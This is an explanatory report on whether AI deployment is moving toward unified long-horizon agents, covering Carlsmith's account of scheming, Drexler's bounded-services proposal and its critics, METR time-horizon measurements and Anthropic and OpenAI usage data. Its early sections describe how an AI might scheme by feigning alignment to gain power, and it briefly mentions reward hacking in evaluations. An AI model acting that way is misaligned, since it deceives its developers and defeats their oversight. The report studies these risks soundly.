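# Measuring whether AI deployment is shifting toward unified long-horizon agents

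## What is a unified long-horizon agent, and why would a shift toward such agents matter?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a task. The model takes an action, such as running code or sending a message, then uses the result to choose its next action, until it finishes or something stops it. Companies use agents for programming, search and customer support. They also use the same models in simpler ways, such as a single call that sorts an incoming email or one stage in an ordinary program.

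The balance between these uses matters to a debate in AI safety. Some researchers worry that a capable AI might scheme, meaning it would pretend to be aligned (to have the aims its developers intended) in order to gain or keep power for its own goals. Several versions of this worry involve a single AI that pursues one goal over a long stretch of work. If companies mostly deploy AI as short, separate, checked components, those versions describe deployed AI less well, and there is somewhat less reason to worry about scheming.

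Long-horizon work has many steps that depend on one another and serve one distant result. Answering a thousand unrelated emails takes a long time but does not qualify, because a mistake in the tenth email does not affect the eleventh. A unified agent uses one continuing process to hold the goal, plan and memory for the whole task. In a modular system, fixed code or people connect separate components that have narrow jobs, and no component pursues the whole goal.

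### One job, three arrangements

Suppose a company wants to move its billing software to a new database. Someone has to work out what each old table holds, design new tables, rewrite every query in the billing program, copy the data across and confirm that each customer still owes the same amount. These steps depend on one another. An early decision to store money in whole cents may break a tax calculation that needs fractions of a cent, and the error may not become apparent until nearly everything else is done.

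(a) The company gives the whole job to one agent, which is a unified long-horizon agent in the full sense. It works on the job over two days, keeps its plan in a notes file, and stops once to ask whether it may drop a column that nobody seems to use. On the second day it runs into the tax problem, traces it to its own earlier choice, changes the tables and redoes the queries that depended on them.

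(b) The company's programmers write a fixed pipeline. One model call converts the definition of a single old table into a new one, another rewrites a single query, and another writes a test. An engineer checks each stage before the next begins. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, calls this pattern prompt chaining and recommends it for tasks that split cleanly into fixed subtasks. No call has a record of the whole migration, so when the tax calculation fails, the engineer has to trace the failure to a cause several stages back.

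(c) A lead agent receives the whole job, drafts a plan for an engineer to approve, and divides the work among forty helpers. Each helper is a new agent that works for under an hour, returns its result and shuts down. Anthropic calls this pattern orchestrator-workers. The lead model decides what the subtasks are, whereas in a pipeline the programmers decide beforehand.

The job is equally long-horizon in all three cases, but in (b) the AI is not unified, because the engineers and their script hold the goal. Conversely, an agent that receives one broken query and tries repairs until a test passes four minutes later is unified, but its task is short. Arrangement (c) is the most likely to be misclassified. An observer would count forty short-lived processes and might call the system modular, although the lead agent holds the goal, the plan and the memory, just as the single agent does in (a).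 Measuring length alone therefore cannot distinguish (a) from (b), and counting components cannot distinguish (b) from (c). Harder cases, such as a lead agent that is replaced every hour by a fresh copy with only the notes to go on, need separate tests.

### How length and unity bear on scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives the most detailed account of what scheming would require. His definition is narrower than the one above, since it covers only models that perform well in training specifically to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. He lists three prerequisites. The model must understand that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. It must have goals that reach beyond the training episode. And it must conclude that scoring well now is a good way to get power for those goals. All three prerequisites assume that the AI is goal-directed, meaning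 that it uses a model of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith flags this assumption as far from innocuous.

An episode, in Carlsmith's sense, is the span of time over which training pushes the model to optimise. If training adjusts a model based on the consequences of its actions up to a month later, the episode lasts a month, regardless of what the engineers call an episode. The second prerequisite matters so much because a schemer behaves well now to gain something later, and a model that cares about nothing after the episode has no later gain to wait for.

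Carlsmith thinks, with qualifications, that longer tasks make models more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode. A model trained on month-long tasks gets practice in reasoning about distant consequences, and it may pick up habits of attention that a schemer would also need. He presents this partly as a hazy intuition. But whether episodes last five minutes or a month, training can't directly reward concern for what happens after they end, and it works against that concern whenever the concern reduces reward within the episode.

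In his other, more concrete route, a developer wants a model to raise next year's profits. Nobody can run a year-long episode many thousands of times, so the developer may instead reward short stretches of work according to their estimated long-run effect. If that succeeds, the developer has deliberately created a beyond-episode goal, though it may not be quite the intended one because the estimates are rough.

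Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model, somewhat more capable than humans, on varied, long-horizon, real-world tasks. He stresses that this is a gut estimate, and adds that training on shorter tasks might be a fairly simple way to lower the probability.

Scheming may also demand more coherent planning than many tasks do, because a schemer must base its good behaviour on a calculation about power and be ready to drop that behaviour when the calculation changes. A model that handles short requests may earn most of its reward through local rules of thumb. A two-day migration, in which the agent has to keep and revise a plan, presumably comes closer to requiring the kind of planning that scheming demands than rewriting one query does.

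Carlsmith illustrates unity with a user who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, and asks an AI for one next step at a time. The AI cares only about the reward for the step it has just proposed. Although the project lasts a year, Carlsmith suggests thinking of such an AI as "a succession of distinct agents" more than as one agent that persists through time. This arrangement works only if the user can recognise a good step when they see one, as the engineer in (b) can. Carlsmith's argument covers systems of several parts only to the extent that developers train the whole system end to end. A system of separately trained parts could still behave in schemer-like ways, but it would fall outside his definition.

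All this is about training, and deployment figures bear on it only indirectly. The two are linked by demand, because if customers pay for two-day migrations, developers have a reason to train models on two-day tasks. The link is loose, since the pipeline in (b) could call the same model that runs the agent in (a). If that model had acquired a power-seeking goal in training, the goal would be present in every call. The pipeline would still give the model fewer opportunities to act on it, because in each call the model sees one table and keeps no notes, and an engineer reviews its work.

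### Bounded services, and the reply that agents will outcompete them

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that even very advanced AI need not take a unified form. His basic unit is the service, which LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* entry defines as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. His main example is a translation system, which could draw on unlimited knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry but would still finish its task once the text was translated. Self-preservation and acquiring resources are useful for goals that concern the indefinite future. High intelligence alone does not give a system such goals, so a highly intelligent service with a bounded task need not have them.

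Drexler argued that a thousand such services working together do not necessarily amount to one large agent. There is no standard way to combine the aims of several agents into one. Services can compete for a task or criticise one another's proposals, and a client can consult one and then its rival, which would make no sense if the two were a single entity. Engineers can also test components separately, limit the information each receives and reset them to control what they retain. In the billing pipeline, a second model might look for errors in the queries that the first has rewritten, but how much that helps depends on how different the two models are. Drexler called diversity among systems essential to independent checks, and using a copy of the first model as the reviewer provides little diversity.

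Drexler also predicted that general, self-directed agents would offer no compelling value, because services, including the service of building new services, could do the same work. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he described agents as useful products of the technology, though not central to it. But he wrote that "no bright line" separates safe services from unsafe agents, that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended, and that people would probably build general agents anyway unless someone actively prevented it.

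The usual reply is that unified agents will perform better. Part of this argument predates Drexler's report. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* criticized an earlier proposal to build AI that only advises and leaves every action to people. One of Branwen's arguments is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the rest of the system can more than double its speed. Human help can even make results worse. From about 2007, chess games between human-computer teams were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes. Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to gather, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source will learn more efficiently, and can still do nothing when action does not help.

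In the billing job, the economic argument is a reason not to have an engineer check every stage, as in (b). It is a weaker argument against a chain of services with no person between them, which Drexler's scheme permits. Drexler also thought that people have little incentive to hand over control of strategic decisions, because speed matters less there and people can evaluate advice before they act on it.

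Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, replied to Drexler that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, but weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. He doubted that many complex tasks can be divided cleanly. For example, while writing his comments he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. The choice of whole cents in the billing database is a small instance of the same difficulty.

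Ngo also argued that someone or something must coordinate the services. An overseer that could combine them for arbitrary tasks would need broad knowledge of the world and probably very long training episodes, so it would bring back the worrying features. The lead agent in (c) is a modest version of such an overseer. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. If so, their main disagreement is about how competitive a system built that way would be. Ngo granted that a superintelligence composed of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

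That crux depends partly on what customers want. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that labs are making AIs more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. But Anthropic reported that its most successful customers had built with simple, composable patterns, and said that a single model call with the right context was enough for many applications. That advice is two years old and reflects what the models of 2024 could be trusted to do. Neither statement includes a count of deployed systems.

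### Signposts and the quantities behind them

Dewar's 2002 handbook *Assumption-Based Planning* defines a signpost as an event or threshold showing that an assumption behind a plan has broken or become dangerously weak. If someone plans dinner on a restaurant patio, assuming fine weather, a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. In this report, a signpost is an observation, specified in advance, that would make it more likely that companies are shifting toward unified long-horizon agents, and a counter-signpost is one that would make it less likely.

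Pherson Associates (2012), in training slides on intelligence analysis, set the standard that the observations used to indicate X should be very unlikely to occur together without X. A rise in agents' working hours does not meet that standard by itself, because slower software tests would also increase those hours.

Much confusion comes from treating four quantities as one. Task size is how long the delegated work would take a skilled person, regardless of how long the AI takes. Run time is how long an agent works in clock time, and cumulative run time adds this up across agents working in parallel. The number of steps is the count of separate actions or model calls. Time between checkpoints is how long the work continues before a person approves, corrects, answers or reviews something. The table applies these quantities to the billing job, using invented figures and assuming that a skilled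 engineer would need 120 hours for the whole migration.

| | (a) One agent | (b) Pipeline of 300 calls in six stages | (c) Lead agent with 40 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task size | 120 hours | 20 minutes per call | 120 hours for the lead; 2.5 hours per helper |
| Run time | 30 hours | 2 minutes per call; 10 hours in all | 9 hours by the clock; 39 hours cumulative |
| Steps | 2,400 | 1 per call; 300 in all | 2,900 in all |
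| Longest time between checkpoints | 20 hours | 100 minutes | 8 hours |

The pipeline in (b) takes more total clock time than the system in (c), although no component of the pipeline works for more than two minutes. The quantities can also change independently. For example, a faster model reduces run time without changing task size, and a model that makes larger edits needs fewer steps for the same task.

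Published figures should be read with the same care. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on the length of turns in Claude Code, its programming agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. These figures measure how long the agent ran, and a person might have needed far longer, or less time, to do the same work.

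Six measures could show whether deployment is shifting toward unified long-horizon agents. The first is the benchmark time horizon, which is the size of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. The second is how long agents run in real products, and the third is how much work they do between human checks, which shows how closely people supervise them. The fourth is agents' share of AI use and revenue, which indicates how common they are compared with simpler uses. The last two concern how unified the systems are. They are persistent memory, meaning information that a system keeps from one session with a user and uses in a later one, and the structure of deployed systems, including which component, if any, holds the whole goal.

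## How long are the tasks that AI models can complete?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, introduced the benchmark time horizon in March 2025. Its plot of horizons against model release dates soon became one of the most widely cited charts of AI progress. A horizon describes task size, so a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

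### How METR measures a horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks that have clear goals and that a program can score. Most come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes two longer tasks. One takes about eight hours and requires a programmer to speed up a tool for testing stock trades by writing code for a graphics processor. The other takes about thirty hours and requires a programmer to repair the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip.

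METR then pays professionals to attempt the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successes in four hours and nine hours give a human time of six hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 percent of the 228 tasks METR was using in early 2026 had no usable timing, so METR relied on an expert's estimate for those.

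Next, METR connects the AI model to a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the result of each action. The model makes six independent attempts at each task, within limits on time and tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which the model gets a passing score without doing the work.

The last step is to fit an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

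P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the predicted chance of success on a task with human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 50 percent. Suppose h is 8 hours and β is 0.6. A one-hour task is three doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.8 and P is about 86 percent. For a 16-hour task, P is about 35 percent. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × 2^(−ln 4/β), which is about 1.6 hours in this example.

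The same curve would put this model's 99% horizon at under two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the calculation suggests how far an "eight-hour model" may be from one that a company could leave alone for eight hours on work where failure is expensive.

A model with a 50 percent success rate on tasks near its horizon may succeed reliably at some of them and fail reliably at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then measured at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted the same task several times, all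 its attempts had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the attempts were independent. So a company could have delegated two-hour jobs to GPT-5 quite safely if they resembled the tasks it always completed, but not if they resembled the tasks it always failed.

The horizon is relevant to long-horizon work because METR wants each task to be one that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people or parallel model calls could each do one. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. By this rule, the billing migration is a single long task and the thousand unrelated emails are many short ones, a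 difference that a count of tokens or model calls would not show.

### The trend since March 2025

On METR's first collection of 170 tasks, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, rising from roughly two seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task collection to 228 tasks by adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Measured on the new collection, time horizons since 2023 had doubled every 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old one.

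Within weeks, the new collection was also too easy. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest METR had. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or less might have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to eight or twenty hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. This correction presumably explains the drop from 14.5 to 12 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

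Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Few experienced programmers can also take a month away from their jobs to attempt one.

METR published its next set of results on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used a new and harder set of tasks, TH2, and found that the horizons of public models now reach up to 27 hours on work with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. A seven-month doubling time would mean a little over threefold growth a year.

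*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, had already estimated that the length of tasks models can complete was growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

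### Why readings from different task collections do not join up

When METR changed its tasks in January, it re-scored older models, and their horizons changed even though the models themselves were the same. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | First collection | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
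| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times GPT-4's on the first collection of tasks and 61 times on the second. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals. Even so, combining an early estimate from one collection with a late estimate from the other would give a growth rate that neither collection supports.

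The November results give a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. They are not directly comparable with METR's January trends, which cover different tasks and periods. The November figure is shorter than the January doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 but longer than the 89 days for models since 2024, so a direct comparison could suggest either an acceleration or a slowdown.

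This problem makes it hard to judge a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. METR reported 27 hours in November, close to the original number, but this does not settle whether the January forecast was too low, because the forecast concerned the old tasks, which could not have reliably measured a model that strong.

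METR combines scores from different task collections only for its trend from 2019 onwards. It could not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in January, so it uses their old scores alongside new scores for later models. Horizons grew several thousandfold over that span, so a 50 percent shift in one reading hardly affects the trend, but a shift that size matters a good deal when judging whether growth sped up between the spring and autumn of 2026.

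The scaffold can affect results too. In January METR also changed its testing software, and it ran five models on the same tasks under both the old and new versions. The estimated horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes for GPT-4o and rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of this difference is noise, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under the old software. A horizon therefore describes a model together with its scaffold, and a company that builds a better or worse scaffold will get a different horizon from the same model.

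Other researchers have applied METR's method to their own problems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports horizons for Project Euler, a set of mathematical programming puzzles. It treats them as summaries specific to that benchmark, which depend on the people used for comparison and on the kind of task. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

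### How far the numbers can be trusted

The formula above assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, instead let difficulty follow any smooth curve that never falls as human time rises, and fitted the curve to METR's 228 tasks. The fitted curve is nearly flat between about two and thirty minutes, so longer tasks in that range are hardly harder for an AI. A model that moves from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore made a much smaller gain than one that moves from 30 minutes to five hours, although both moves are tenfold. Their two versions of the curve predicted held-out results better than the formula's straight line did on all twelve of their accuracy measures.

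The corrections are largest for models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, while the old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that the same relation between time and difficulty may not hold beyond about 30 hours, where the curve could become flat again or steep. METR's newest tasks extend into that range, and Nguyen and Fithian's check does not cover them.

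Their analysis also gives each AI a general ability score, based on its results at every task, short and long. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. A model that improves at everything will thus show a longer horizon, even if it has gained no special ability to stay on track through a long plan. The horizon does show that models can now finish long, connected tasks, which matters most for deployment, but it is weaker evidence about why they can.

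The human times are a separate source of error. METR treats each one as exactly known, although it may come from a few attempts or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for that uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a reported ten hours could be anything from about four to 23 hours.

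The direction of the error is unclear. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for a long time and failed, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the background knowledge of someone who does the same work every day. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. An engineer who had maintained the billing software for years might make the same change in far less time, and in that case an agent with a two-hour horizon could not replace two hours of that engineer's day.

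ErnestScribbler also notes that the public data cannot rule out that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the estimated doubling time would be wrong.

Horizons at 80% success deserve more caution than those at 50%. This matters to a company deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, because it needs the agent to be reliable. METR (2026) explained in a January note on the measure's limitations that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, and cannot fit its top and bottom separately. As a result, a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR has argued that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar and that trends at higher reliability should follow them. But some of that similarity comes from the formula. If β were the same for every model, the 80% horizon would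 be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two would grow at the same rate. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, contends that the published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. Moss also fitted four reasonable statistical models to the January data and found that they matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

The recent doubling time seems fairly reliable for tasks like METR's, and any one horizon estimate is accurate to within a factor of about two. Forecasts that extend the trend for several years have much less evidence behind them.

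### Checkable tasks and tasks that need judgment

All of these horizons are measured on tasks that a program can score. Much real work can't be scored this way, because the goal may change halfway through, other people may have to agree, or colleagues may differ about whether the result is good. METR found in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

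The November update included tasks of this sort from AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which reports on MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, and that on coding and optimisation tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

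A likely reason for the difference is that training by reinforcement learning requires a score for each attempt. A program can score code or a proof, but nobody can easily score the choice of a research direction, and it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. The research group Epoch AI found that measured progress had accelerated mainly on programming and mathematics benchmarks, and warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to verify.

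OpenAI's internal data suggest that the gap is large. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, measured how coding agents speed up the company's own research. The agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). For a model with a 27-hour horizon and the β of 0.6 used above, the formula predicts about 87 percent success on a three-hour task. The comparison is rough because the models may differ. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

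In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's measure badly overstates what AI can do in practice. Naam calculates that horizons at 80% success are 33 times longer on METR's scale than for the same models in OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times longer than in Google's. Other ratios Naam gives imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

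These multiples are rough estimates. Naam's METR figures are 80% horizons converted from scores on a more general index of AI capability, not horizons that METR measured, and 80% horizons are the least dependable part of METR's results. The internal data are also flawed because employees sometimes delegate impossible or badly specified tasks, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Anthropic has published nothing as detailed, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, Naam's conclusion agrees in direction with METR's own experiments with messy tasks. If the true gap were only a third of Naam's estimate, it would still be about tenfold, or a year of progress at the current rate.

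### What a longer horizon means for deployment

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 27 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go that a programmer would write and then revise. An agent might therefore finish a 27-hour task in a few hours, so how long agents work in real products has to be measured separately.

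The horizon also does not predict which arrangement a company will choose. With the same 27-hour horizon and β of 0.6, and setting aside the doubts about extending the curve, a single agent would have about a 22 percent chance of completing the whole 120-hour billing migration. The pipeline uses the same model for 300 calls, each equivalent to 20 minutes of an engineer's work. Each call would succeed about 98 percent of the time, which would still leave six or seven faulty results for the engineers to find.

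If the horizon grows tenfold, to 270 hours, the single agent's chance of success rises to about 67 percent, and the pipeline's expected number of faulty results falls to about one. The better model makes the unified agent plausible for the first time, but it also makes the pipeline cheaper to supervise. A company could reasonably give the entire job to the agent, or keep the pipeline and employ fewer engineers to check it.

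A short horizon would be more informative than a long one, because companies can't get much use from unified agents on work that models cannot finish. Public models became able to finish many software tasks of several hours some time ago. METR's chart measures what models can do rather than how customers use them, so further increases would not show whether customers are handing over whole projects or making single calls.

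## How long do deployed agents work before they stop?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed figures from their usage logs, which record what people let agents do in practice. Anthropic timed individual turns in Claude Code. OpenAI added up the hours that each user's agents ran per day in Codex, its agent for programming and, increasingly, other office work. OpenAI also estimated how long a skilled person would have taken to do the tasks that people gave Codex.

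### Turns in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose to over 45 minutes before declining somewhat from mid-January.

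These long turns are rare. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), so a turn above the 99.9th percentile comes up roughly once in 250 sessions.

The data cover only interactive sessions, in which a person types requests and reads the replies, in one product that people use mostly for programming. Anthropic also sells API access, which lets customers' own software call its models directly. It cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it has no turn lengths for the agents customers build. Its June study also left out non-interactive use of Claude Code, which Anthropic described as a substantial share of activity.

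The missing non-interactive use probably includes both extremes. A script that calls a model once for each table in a billing database is about as modular as AI use gets, while an agent left to run overnight may be a unified agent on a long job.

### Hours per day in Codex

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex users with personal accounts, those with business accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. For each person, they added up the running time of every turn the person started on a given day. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had a total of 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, nearly 88 percent more than on April 7.

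A day can contain 71 hours of run time because the total counts parallel agents separately. Three agents that each run for almost 24 hours produce about 71 hours, and so do 284 turns of 15 minutes. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the research, confirms that the heaviest users spread their hours over several parallel agents. The total therefore doesn't show how long any agent worked without a break, or whether the agents were working on one project or dozens of unrelated ones.

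The totals also count each turn entirely toward the day on which it began, even if it runs past midnight. The researchers included pauses of up to 30 minutes but removed longer ones, because a long pause usually means that the agent is waiting for its user. A 25-minute wait for a software test therefore counts as run time, but a 40-minute wait does not. Anthropic measures the time elapsed between the start and end of a turn, so its figures would include both waits.

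OpenAI's staff are unusual users because they have no limits on how much AI they use, know the models well, and share techniques with one another. Johnston and colleagues present them as a view of what use may look like once most obstacles to adoption are gone. Daily run time was substantially lower outside the company, but also growing. At the 99th percentile, it rose by roughly 25 percent for business accounts and 50 percent for personal ones over the period studied. Udinmwen reported that by November, the heaviest users among AI researchers were spending $23,000 a day on computing for coding agents. Spending that high indicates a lot of agent work, but it doesn't show how long each run lasted, because many short runs could cost as much as a few long ones.

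### How large are the tasks that people delegate?

Johnston and colleagues also estimated task size, using a random sample of 0.1 percent of personal accounts, limited to users who had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data. They used GPT-5 mini, a small model, to estimate from a user's conversation with Codex how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need to do the task without AI. They instructed the model to exclude waiting, approvals and the AI's run time. For each month, they calculated the share of active users who had sent at least one request above a given size.

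The share of these users who sent at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May 2026. Over the same period, the share who sent at least one that would take a person an hour or more rose from 35.4 to 70.2 percent.

One large request in a month is enough to count a user, so this figure does not mean that a quarter of requests were day-long projects. The share also rises when people use Codex more. If each request has a 1 percent chance of being an eight-hour task, someone who sends ten requests a month has about a 10 percent chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends fifty has about a 39 percent chance. But heavier use is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If all users were alike and the proportion of eight-hour requests had stayed the same, each user would have had to send about 14 times as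 many requests in May as in December.

The estimates are rough, and OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact." To check the classifier, the researchers gave it 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. The classifier can evidently tell easy problems from hard ones, but contest problems are short and self-contained, so the check is weak evidence of whether an "eight-hour" request would take eight hours.

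A task can also be large without being long-horizon. METR's rules exclude work that splits into independent pieces, but the instructions to OpenAI's classifier do not, so a request to correct two hundred unrelated web pages could count as eight hours of work, just as a database migration could.

Finally, the figures cover what people asked Codex to do, whether or not it succeeded. OpenAI's later data on its own research give some idea of how often agents succeed. In March 2026, agents completed 13 percent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, without human intervention, and by October they completed 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate for two- to four-hour tasks doubled over the same months. In October, agents still failed or needed help on about two-thirds of the four- to eight-hour tasks.

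### The deployment overhang, and why hours and minutes do not compare

Anthropic concluded from its data that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If the overhang is large, companies could delegate much longer tasks as soon as they trust their current models, without waiting for better ones.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly through several model releases. Anthropic argued that turn lengths should have jumped with each release if better models were the only cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while people intervened less often in each session. Both observations fit an overhang, but neither is decisive. People may take weeks to try a new model on bigger jobs, which would smooth out any jump. Anthropic also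 released new models during those months, so its staff may have been responding to better models rather than using abilities that earlier ones already had.

Anthropic also pointed to METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours, about seven times Anthropic's 42-minute figure for the 99.9th percentile turn. It cautioned that the two figures are not directly comparable but thought that together they suggested an overhang. METR's figure measures how long a task would take a person, while Anthropic's measures how long the agent runs. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, it finishes a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. A 42-minute turn could then cover almost the whole task, and the apparent gap would disappear.

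The two are easy to confuse, as the analytics company Jellyfish did in a newsletter on coding agents. *AI Agent Autonomy* used METR's seven-month doubling time to predict that agents would be able to run for as long as four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

No fixed rate converts one measure into the other either, because agents differ too much in speed. In preliminary experiments for *AgentTime* (2026), researchers asked two agents to rebuild existing computer programs. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, took 85 minutes on average, and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, took 17.5 minutes. Their programs passed similar shares of the tests, 65 and 60 percent respectively. If a company switched from the first agent to the second, its average run would shrink by about four-fifths even if it delegated the same work.

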